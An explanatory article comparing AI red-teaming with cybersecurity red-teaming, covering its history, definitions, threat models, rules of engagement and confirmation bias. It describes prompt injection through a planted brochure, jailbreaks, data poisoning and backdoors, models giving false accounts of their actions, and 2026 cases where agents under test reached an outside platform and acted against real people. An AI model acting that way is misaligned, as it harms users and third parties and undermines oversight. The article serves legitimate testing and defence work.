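# Independent red-teaming of AI systems, and how it differs from cybersecurity red-teaming

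## What is AI red-teaming, and where does it come from?

AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a system built on one, for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. A red team is a group that acts as an adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, an organisation or a system. Militaries used red teams first, then computer security specialists adopted the method, and AI developers took it from them. Many red teams work for the company whose product they attack. An independent red team consists of people who did not build the system, although the developer may still pay them, limit what they can see or control what they publish.

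Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads documents in a shared folder and email from outside the company, answers questions about them, and sends email in an employee's name. An ordinary tester would check that it finds the right contract and writes to the right customer. A red team starts with a person who wants something from the company, such as a fraudster who wants an invoice paid into a new account or an employee curious about a salary list he has no right to see. The team tries to achieve that person's goal, within agreed limits, and records what happened.

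### War games and tiger teams

Sources disagree about where the "red" in "red-teaming" comes from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that, according to the paper, the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. In an interview with The Parallax (*Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*), Micah Zenko, who wrote the book *Red Team*, derives it from the Soviet Red Army and dates the term to the 1960s. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which draws partly on Zenko's work, also gives the 1960s, and says that American planners used a red team to model Soviet behaviour and a blue team to model their own side's.

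By the early 2000s, the US military used "red teaming" to mean more than playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the Secretary of Defense, also counts devil's advocates who attack a plan's assumptions, and advisers whose judgment is independent of the organisation's normal process. In one example, small groups of young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees, and no classified information about the American missile defence system, had to design countermeasures against it and often build them. Several of the devices reached flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the exercise had much effect on the missile defence programme.

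In computing, people first called such groups tiger teams. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes a tiger team's attack on Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once. The US Air Force was considering Multics for a single computer that would serve users with different security clearances. Between March 1972 and June 1973, the evaluators found ways around its controls in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They judged it better designed than its contemporaries but still not certifiably secure. They also noted that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence", a limit that also applies to AI red-teaming.

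A much larger exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, followed in June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces attacking American infrastructure and military networks. The rules limited about 30 specialists to laptops from local shops, software from the internet and unclassified government targets, the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. As a result, the department set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

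In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed doing the same for AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop held at Oxford a year earlier. They recommended that AI researchers adopt good practices from fields with longer experience of technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Their example was extensive red-teaming, which workshop participants thought was clearly valuable. They wanted AI developers to use it against safety problems as well as security holes, so the term already had a broader meaning than in computer security.

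In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release. *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that there were 41 of them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 2,000 volunteers tried to make language models misbehave at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in August 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that made red-team results part of federal oversight of the most powerful models. The US government has since rescinded the order.

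### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. A system is what people use. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) notes that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. In the company assistant, the model only writes text. Other programs fetch the documents, check what the employee may open, and turn some of the model's output into an email sent outside the company. If the assistant emails the salary list to a stranger, the model wrote the message, but the surrounding software gave it the list and allowed the email to go out.

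This matters for testing because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put proper controls around them. For example, a model that is easily fooled does less damage if the mail program blocks messages to anyone outside the company, while a model that is harder to fool might do more damage if it can access every mailbox and nobody notices its one mistake.

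Microsoft red-teamed both the model and the product when it built GPT-4 into its search product, Bing Chat. More than 20 of its specialists first tested the model without any of Microsoft's safeguards (measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter). Later, more than 50 attacked the application in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place. They already had a list of risks from the earlier tests, but still found new ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft concluded that developers need to test both the model and the product, since many risks depend on what the product does.

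### What the term covers

In its narrowest sense, AI red-teaming means typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. The aim is usually a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules, which can be a few sentences of plain English. At the DEF CON event, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, participants coaxed eight models into, for example, asserting a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET's analysts think this use of the term is too narrow because it leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input, as well as attackers who steal the model or tamper with its data.

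The Frontier Model Forum defines red-teaming more broadly, as a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and extends it to data, infrastructure and applications. Majumdar and colleagues go further and propose that a red team work on an AI product from its proposal until its retirement. The team would ask early on whether the problem needs AI at all, and would examine the organisation's incentives and governance as well as its software.

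Definitions also differ on who does the red-teaming. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and classify it as ordinary software testing. The 2023 executive order, which Feffer and colleagues quote, describes a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Taken literally, the CISA definition would exclude Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, because employees did it. Few in the industry use the term that narrowly, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the Bing Chat exercise first among its case studies.

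Under the narrow definition, red-teaming the company assistant means an afternoon of prompting it. Under the broad one, the team would also find out who can add files to the shared folder, what the assistant may send without approval, and who would be told if something went wrong. A company could say it had "red-teamed" its product after either exercise. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and found no agreement on purpose, threats, team or reporting. Only half came with public examples of the harmful behaviour the testers had found. The researchers also warn that invoking red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A common vocabulary may come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a technical specification on red-teaming. The two international standards bodies registered it as a project in April 2025, and its scope includes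 definitions.

### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Three related activities are often called red-teaming. In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system and list the holes they find. A cyber red team imitates a realistic attack on an organisation's computers, premises and staff, often without warning the defenders. Red teams often use penetration tests, as The Parallax notes in introducing its interview with Zenko. A penetration tester hired by a company might look for a way into its mail server. A red team playing a fraudster would try to get an invoice paid, and may be able to do so with a letter to the accounts department, without touching the server.

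A benchmark tests every model on the same items and scores them the same way, so that people can compare results. Red-teamers, by contrast, change their approach as they learn what works. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own operations, describes AI red-teaming as an effort to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by emulating real attacks on whole systems.

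*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has blurred the distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking. When Google DeepMind tested its Gopher model, one language model wrote the provocative questions, Gopher answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful answers. Saving those questions and giving them to another model turns them into a benchmark. Microsoft did something similar by hand, using examples from the Bing Chat sessions as starting points for larger measurement sets.

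An audit checks whether an organisation meets stated criteria, such as a law or its own policy. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses, since staff who expect a verdict have reason to keep quiet. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company logs every email its AI assistant sends, while red-teamers would try to get the assistant to send an improper email that nobody reading the log would question.

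### Four kinds of test

Before testing, a red team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would harm. It has to be specific enough to test. "An outsider with no account, who can send the company documents, wants a payment redirected" is specific enough, but "someone hacks the assistant" is too vague. The threat model also limits the methods the team can use. In this example, the team can't edit the shared folder, because an outsider couldn't. Different threat models lead to different tests, four of which matter most here.

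Misuse testing treats the user as the adversary. Testers ask whether someone could use the assistant to do serious harm, such as writing convincing fraudulent letters to a thousand pensioners, and how much the assistant would add to what that person could already do. Dangerous subjects require specialist testers. Over six months in 2023, the AI developer Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tested whether its models could help a bad actor. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic believes that one alarming answer proves little, because real harm would require precise and reliable information across many tasks. Anthropic also taught the experts how to jailbreak the models, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

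Tests of input manipulation focus on the means of attack, which is crafted material that makes a model break its rules or ignore its instructions. They include jailbreaks when the safeguard itself is under test. They also include prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material a model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. For example, an outsider might send the company a brochure containing text meant for its AI assistant. When an employee asks for a summary, a vulnerable assistant follows the instructions in the brochure instead of hers. The employee is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak she would be the attacker.

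In data poisoning, an adversary changes a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from or retrieves. Brundage and colleagues listed it among the weaknesses of AI systems in 2018. Someone with access to the company's shared folder could alter the page of suppliers' bank details, and every employee who asked the assistant for them would then get the fraudster's account number. The page would need only a false fact, not an instruction. Poisoned training data can do subtler damage by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular word, is present. According to CSET, Google's red team also tests for backdoors.

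The remaining kind of test includes the human overseer, whose review or approval is meant to stop an AI system's harmful actions, as part of the system under test. Suppose an employee must approve every email that the assistant sends outside the company. Testers try to get her to approve a harmful one, perhaps by giving it a harmless-looking summary or by making it the fortieth request of the afternoon. Deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that harms security is called social engineering, and cyber red teams have long practised it through phishing emails and impersonation. With AI, the deception may come from an outsider working through the assistant, or from the model itself, which may give a false account of what it is about to do. Sinha and colleagues liken deception by the model to an insider threat, since the software has become the adversary.

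## How does it differ from cybersecurity red-teaming?

A cyber red team tests whether an attacker could reach something valuable inside an organisation, and whether the defenders would notice. An AI red team tests what people can get a model, or a product built on one, to do. Both exercises go through roughly the same stages. The parties agree on a scope and a threat model, then on rules of engagement (the exercise's limits, permissions and reporting duties). The team attacks the system and reports what it finds, and the system's owner fixes the problems. The work differs at every stage, partly because AI differs from other software and partly because the two professions have had little contact.

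Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming, noting which stages of an exercise each covered. *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (Sinha et al., 2025) reports that none of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none mentioned agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning for weak points, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

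Papers don't fully show what red teams do in practice, though. Researchers who find a new jailbreak have little reason to describe a contract or a network scan, and companies publish few of their engagements. Microsoft's AI red team has attacked ordinary software too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video component, in an AI app that processes video. The old component had a flaw unrelated to AI that let attackers make the app's server send requests for them.

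### Scope and threat model

Suppose the company with the AI assistant hires one team of each kind. The cybersecurity team starts with what the company could lose, such as money, customer records or a week's trading. Security specialists group such losses under confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data they shouldn't) and availability (the system stops working). The team then picks a likely attacker and uses reports of real attacks to work out that attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. If a gang has been redirecting supplier payments through stolen email accounts, the team tries the same thing. It can't try everything in the time it has, so it concentrates on the attacks the company is most likely to suffer.

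An AI red team is more likely than a cybersecurity team to start from a list of things the model must not do. CSET's account of a workshop it held in December 2024 describes exercises in which testers receive such instructions and prompt the model repeatedly, changing strategy as they go. Most exercises cover a single model in isolation, which saves time but leaves out much of what determines the harm. CSET gives the example of a hacker who gets help from a language model. The value of that help depends on his skill, what he does with the answers and the network he is attacking, and a test of the model alone doesn't cover the network. Developers have an excuse for testing this way, since they sell the same model to many customers and can't know what each will connect it to.

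The two teams also look for different harms. Sinha and colleagues describe cyber red-teaming as mostly concerned with economic or reputational damage to an organisation. AI red teams also look for harm to users, such as damage to their mental health, and to people who have never used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to automate. If the company's assistant gives dangerous advice to an employee in distress, that could be an AI team's most serious finding of the exercise. A cyber team might have nothing to report, because nobody broke in, no data leaked and the server kept running.

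That example has no attacker, which complicates the threat model. CSET surveyed 23 tools for AI red-teaming and related evaluations in *AI Red-Teaming Design*, and warned that a tool built around one threat can mislead a team worried about another. For example, a tool might use prompt injection to trick an office assistant into emailing confidential information. It would reveal little about the risk that the same assistant, while working for a well-meaning employee, destroys part of the company's infrastructure on its own.

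Even when there is an attacker, AI researchers often describe the attacker poorly. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of jailbreak researchers who don't check whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search, or who pursue small gains in the attack success rate without considering what harm would follow. Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI experts overlook insiders, and that real attacks are often cruder than those in academic papers. Cybersecurity red teams seem to describe attackers better, but they rely on records of past attacks, and there are few of these for a new kind of AI product. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models if they have some grounding in reality.

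AI and cybersecurity red-teaming require different expertise because they look for different harms. A cyber team needs people who understand networks and software, and often people who can persuade staff to let them in. The team can usually tell whether it has succeeded, for example by checking whether it can open the payroll files. A network specialist has no such way to check whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise bringing in chemists or virologists for weapons risks, and psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social risks. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, most employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and most testing takes place only in English.

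### Rules of engagement

Breaking into someone's computers without permission is generally a crime, so a cyber red team needs written permission. The rules of engagement set out the scope, the threat model, the legal position and what the team must not do. They also specify when the team will report, when the host will make repairs and whether anyone may publish. In the invoice-fraud exercise, the rules might let the team send phishing emails to the accounts department but not to anyone's private address, and require it to stop before any money moves. Sinha and colleagues stress that the host also has duties, including giving legal protection to testers who act in good faith.

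Cybersecurity red-teaming can be regulated in detail, as it is for European banks. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat-led" tests, which copy the methods of groups likely to attack the institution. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, made these tests compulsory for financial firms selected by the authorities, normally at least once every three years. Specialists in threat intelligence first study who might attack the bank and how. The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise without telling the staff who defend it. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank sends the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the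 weaknesses.

DORA also limits who may do the testing. Banks that the EU classes as significant, broadly the largest ones, must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authorities approve, but they must use external testers for every third test. Even when they use their own staff, the threat intelligence must come from outside the firm. External testers must have demonstrated expertise and either hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct. They also need independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test properly, and insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. A mistake could stop customers' payments, since the testers are attacking a working bank.

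AI red-teaming has developed with far fewer agreed rules than cybersecurity red-teaming. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that the field had no established best practices. This is probably partly because anyone with an ordinary account can attack a chatbot without negotiating access first. Those testers have only the provider's terms of use to rely on, and according to Sinha and colleagues, the leading providers' terms often don't protect researchers acting in good faith.

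Rules for an AI exercise also have to protect testers from what they read. To test whether a model will write sexual abuse or incitement to violence, someone has to try to make it do so and judge the results, perhaps for weeks. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to the one social media content moderators face. Majumdar and colleagues report that both the material and the habit of thinking like an abuser can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams limit this exposure and offer services to help people recover. A host could write both into the rules, along with a tester's right to refuse a subject. Automated scoring would reduce the reading, but someone would still have to check a sample of the scores.

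### When the system under test breaks the rules

In cybersecurity red-teaming, rules of engagement traditionally restrain the testers. In AI red-teaming, they may also need to restrain the system being tested. Unlike a mail server, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own) sometimes searches for another company's network during a test.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, reported that models being tested at OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform that AI researchers use (ASD, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, had to complete a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. Sibenco, an Australian advisory firm, describes further incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which arose in the test environment of one outside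 testing company, Irregular. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

Sibenco notes that the test environments were deliberately permissive or misconfigured, so these cases are little evidence of how often a finished product would do such things. They are more useful as evidence about testing itself, because the agents affected outsiders who had not agreed to be involved, whereas a cyber red team's host has agreed to the attack.

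ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, applies to tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with the model's safeguards reduced or switched off to measure its full capabilities. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to contain the agent. An instruction to stay within scope is a weak limit when testers don't yet know whether the agent will follow instructions.

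The limits therefore have to come from the "testing harness", ASD's term for the controls, tools, monitoring and other infrastructure around the agent. ASD advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to give the agent few permissions and short-lived login credentials that staff can revoke, and to test the emergency shutdown to confirm that operators can isolate the system. ASD wrote the guidance mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and it does not cover agents in ordinary use.

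For the company's assistant, the harness might include a copy of the mail system that delivers only to dummy accounts. The testers could then let the assistant try to send out the salary list without a stranger receiving it. But containment makes a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening that access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

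### The attack

A cyber red team usually gathers information about a company, scans for weak points, gets into one machine and moves from there to others until it reaches its goal. It may also walk into the building or phone the help desk. It tries to avoid setting off alarms, because the exercise tests the company's security staff as well as its defences.

An AI red team that works only through prompts has no network to cross and often no defenders to hide from. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts think such prompting resembles stress-testing a program more than traditional cyber red-teaming. Cyber teams also share mature collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that most AI red-teaming tools were research code that often went unmaintained and ignored the software around the model. Some newer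 AI tools, including AISI's Inspect and Microsoft's PyRIT, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes as useful, automate the tedious parts of prompting.

Results are also harder to repeat. A flaw in ordinary software usually works every time until someone changes the software or its settings. Language models typically choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail many times and then succeed. If an attack works on average once in a hundred independent tries, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once, and one who tries it a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance. An attacker can easily script a hundred tries. AI red teams therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure, and the figure means little without the number of tries.

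An AI red-team result also means little unless readers know who or what judged the model's outputs. Two competent people can disagree about whether a page of advice is harmful, but they would rarely disagree about whether a cybersecurity red team opened the payroll files. A developer may also change the model or its safeguards a week after the exercise. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot under specific conditions.

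Like AI results, cyber results describe a system only at the time of the test, since companies install new software and hire new people. They also don't carry over from one organisation to the next. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that in August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, drew lessons from two of its own exercises that had ended very differently. However, a cyber team can usually repeat a successful break-in the next morning, while an AI team may need a hundred attempts to see the same failure again.

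The cause of a successful attack is often harder to find in an AI model than in ordinary software. According to Sinha and colleagues, common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a form that accepts commands instead of only a name, or a wrongly set access right. An engineer can find such a mistake by reading the code. A model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and none of them holds a rule about, for example, salary lists. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting these numbers, but they often can't explain a particular failure. The cause may be particular pieces of training data whose effect appears only much later, or in rare situations that nobody thought to test.

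Cybersecurity testers also sometimes work on systems they can't inspect, such as a program supplied without its source code or one that customers can reach only over the internet. Someone still has code for those programs that a person can read, whereas even the developer of a large AI model can't look up how it will behave.

### Reporting and repair

A cyber red team's report typically describes the route of the attack, the weaknesses that made it possible, and what the defenders noticed or missed. Sinha and colleagues say the team should demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host should work with the team on a fix. A useful AI report needs more detail about the test conditions, including the exact model version, its settings, the number of tries and how the team judged success. CSET suggests also testing a version of the model without safeguards, so that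 readers can see how much the safeguards contribute.

Rating the severity of AI flaws and disclosing them raise their own problems, partly because developers build their models in similar ways. Researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data from its models, and OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination could have prevented this.

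The two seem to differ most in how flaws are repaired. A programmer can often close a hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code, and the red team can check that the attack no longer works. An AI developer can train a model to refuse or put a filter in front of it, but the attack may still work when reworded or tried again. Some AI flaws have gone unfixed for a long time. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it, and according to Sinha and colleagues they have made little progress in preventing this. ASD regards prompt injection as impossible to fix and urges controls in the harness around the model, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

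But cybersecurity also has flaws like these, and Sinha and colleagues name two. The first is Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next. These predictions leave traces that an attacker can use to work out secret data, and there is no general fix that leaves the processors unchanged. The second is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. It was designed to accept routes on trust, so one network can announce a false route and draw in traffic meant for another. Too much of the internet depends on the protocol for anyone to replace it.

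The industry manages both by blocking the attacks it knows about, making new ones harder to carry out and adding further layers of defence in case one fails. The same approach would work for the company's assistant. Even if nobody can stop a malicious brochure from fooling the model, the payment system can still refuse a new bank account until an employee has telephoned the supplier. Both fields have flaws without a complete patch, but these are the exception in cybersecurity and include many of the best-known flaws in AI.

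Sinha and colleagues also borrow cybersecurity's way of keeping records, which uses one catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual vulnerabilities in particular products. Prompt injection would be a type of weakness that stays open indefinitely, while each attack on a particular assistant would be a separate entry that someone could fix and close. Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with, because the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

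| Stage | Cyber red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Starts from the organisation's losses and a likely attacker | Often starts from a list of unwanted behaviours; counts harm to users and society |
| Rules of engagement | Written permission, red lines, legal protection | Often only terms of use; must also protect testers and contain the system |
| Attack | Moves step by step towards a goal and avoids detection | Varies prompts and other inputs over many tries |
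| Report | Traces the route and what the defenders missed | Gives success rates, test conditions and the judge |
| Repair | Usually a specific fix; sometimes only layered defence | Usually fewer failures rather than none, plus limits around the model |

### A branch of cybersecurity or a field of its own?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and that the two should merge. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether it leads through a model or a mail server, so a team that tests only one doesn't imitate an attacker as a red team is meant to. Cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, threat modelling, disclosure channels and shared tools, and extending them should be easier than building new ones. It has also absorbed new technology before, including the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices. The merger would change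 both sides. Cyber teams, for example, would have to learn to attack models.

Others in the field tend to agree. Spring and Bawa note that organisations have used established software testing methods for over four decades, and they warn AI evaluators against reinventing them. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff of Microsoft's AI red team points to cybersecurity's shared language of risk as a model for AI security. The stages of AI and cybersecurity red-teaming are also converging. OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guides, divides AI red-teaming into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). These run from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, much like those of a cyber exercise, and include several that the 99 AI papers left out.

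The case for a merger rests more on argument than on evidence. Six of the seven people who wrote the Software Engineering Institute's review also wrote the paper that calls for merging, so the two are hardly independent. The review also took its list of stages from the cybersecurity literature, so AI papers were bound to look incomplete, even where a stage would have served no purpose. For example, a team that tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may have no network to scan. Sinha and colleagues also offer no trial in which a merged team found more problems than two separate teams did.

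The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from other software. Sinha and colleagues cite proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate programmes to reward people who report them. They also cite the worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. One of their references, *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, comes from TrojAI, a company that sells AI security. It distinguishes cyber red-teaming, which deals with networks, software and infrastructure, from AI red-teaming, which deals with the behaviour, decisions and outputs of models. CSET, which does not sell AI security, takes a similar view in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, treating prompt-based testing and cyber red-teaming as distinct tests that need different environments and expertise and cannot replace each other.

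According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that AI red-teaming should go beyond technical stress tests to involve the public and address inequalities of power. A security firm could run such an exercise, but its skill in breaking into networks would be little help in deciding which harms to look for.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. Their argument is convincing in the case of the fraudster who wants an invoice paid. He might plant instructions in a brochure, steal a password, or use the brochure to get the password, and two teams that never spoke could both miss the combined route. Separate disclosure centres would have the same problem, because the flaw would be partly in the model and partly in its permissions.

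The reply is weaker when nobody has to break into the system to cause harm. A model can help an amateur make a weapon, or deepen a teenager's despair, in an ordinary conversation with an ordinary user. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend hiring virologists and psychologists. If the virologist has to choose the questions and judge the answers, cybersecurity contributes the contract and the reporting practices but little of the testing itself.

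The incidents of 2026 showed both an overlap with cybersecurity and a difference from it. Isolating networks and revoking credentials are ordinary cybersecurity work, and AISI rebuilt its test environment with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But the existing framework had not prepared testers for a target that attacks third parties. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues judged that misaligned systems either posed very little risk for the time being or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The 2026 cases also began in tests, but they affected real people and an outside platform.

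Merging the two kinds of red-teaming therefore makes most sense for AI products that are connected to other systems, and for the rules, contracts and reporting of any exercise. It makes less sense for choosing and judging tests of what a model tells people. A European bank could need both kinds. If it used an AI assistant in a critical function such as payments, the assistant would seem to fall within DORA's threat-led tests, and the red team would have to know how to attack a model. Those tests were not designed to check whether the assistant gives customers ruinous advice.

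## Why might outsiders find risks that developers miss?

The usual argument for outside testers is that the people who build a system share assumptions that lead them to overlook some of its failures. Outsiders don't have to be better testers to help, as long as they overlook different things. Suppose a development team misses 30 per cent of the serious flaws in its product and an outside team misses 50 per cent. If the two teams' misses are statistically independent, only 15 per cent of the flaws go undetected. If the outsiders miss everything the developers missed, 30 per cent go undetected, the same as without outside testing.

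### How builders come to overlook a flaw

The developers of the company's AI assistant designed it to find contracts and write to customers, so they test it with the questions an honest employee would ask. They also believe it tells employees only what they are allowed to know. To check, they use an ordinary account to ask for the salary list, and the assistant refuses. They are less likely to ask for the average salary in a department with only one member, which would reveal that person's salary, because they think of the restriction as protecting a document and this question doesn't mention one.

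Some test results are unclear, such as when an AI assistant answers a question oddly once and then normally on the next three tries. Developers who believe in the design can attribute the odd answer to chance, and a launch the next week gives them a reason to. Similar bias occurs in ordinary software development. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that people comparing design options tend to ignore results that contradict their preconceptions, and that confirmation bias sometimes leads programmers to misidentify the cause of a failure.

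Outsiders may not know which questions the developers had in mind, so they ask different ones. They also did not choose the design or promise a manager that it works, so they have less reason to dismiss an odd answer and may spend hours trying to reproduce it.

### Four causes of blind spots

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Honest, competent developers can have it even when they are under no pressure to finish. Three other causes can make them miss the same flaw, and each needs a different remedy.

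One reason is that developers may lack the expertise to recognize a risk, however open-minded they are. A doctor or virologist on staff could fill this gap as well as an outsider could, but companies often look outside because they don't employ the right people. For example, OpenAI had scientists test how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

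Incentives can also lead developers to downplay risks. A manager may understand a flaw and still call it minor because fixing it would delay the launch. Better reasoning won't fix that, and outside testers have their own incentives, particularly when the developer pays them.

In groupthink, members of a group keep their doubts to themselves because everyone else seems to agree. An engineer may notice a model's odd answer, for example, and say nothing. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence analysts unanimously dismissed Arab troop movements before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. After the war, Israel set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. The "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees, is a partly fictional version of this practice.

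Hiring outsiders may remove only some of these causes. If the maker of a medical chatbot hires a firm of security engineers, the engineers will have no attachment to the design, but the team will still lack a doctor.

### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on confirmation bias is a number puzzle from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which they had to discover. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and he told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

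A 19-year-old first-year student went through these steps in 17 minutes:

| Numbers she tried | Wason's answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | All fit | Start with any number and add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | Both fit | The middle number is the average of the other two (wrong) |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | Both fit | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
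| 12 8 4 | Does not fit | Keep adding the same number (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Fits | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

Her first four sets all went up in twos and fitted the real rule, so none of them could show her that "add two" was too narrow. The set 1 2 3 would have shown her this at once, because it breaks "add two" but Wason would still have said that it fitted. Her next three rules were nearly the same rule in different words, since all the numbers she tried for them were evenly spaced.

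Only six students were right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four. For every set that agreed with a reason they had given, the six also tried an average of about 1.8 that conflicted with one, whereas the others tried about one conflicting set for every four that agreed. One of the six started with even numbers too, but her fourth set was 6 4 2. Wason said it did not fit the rule, and she soon turned to irregular sets such as 8 54 98, finding the rule in nine minutes overall.

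Being told they were wrong helped many of the other students. Thirteen announced only one wrong rule, and ten of them got it right on their next attempt. As Wason points out, in real life no authority tells us whether our conclusions are right. A developer who announces that a product is safe may not hear otherwise until somebody attacks it.

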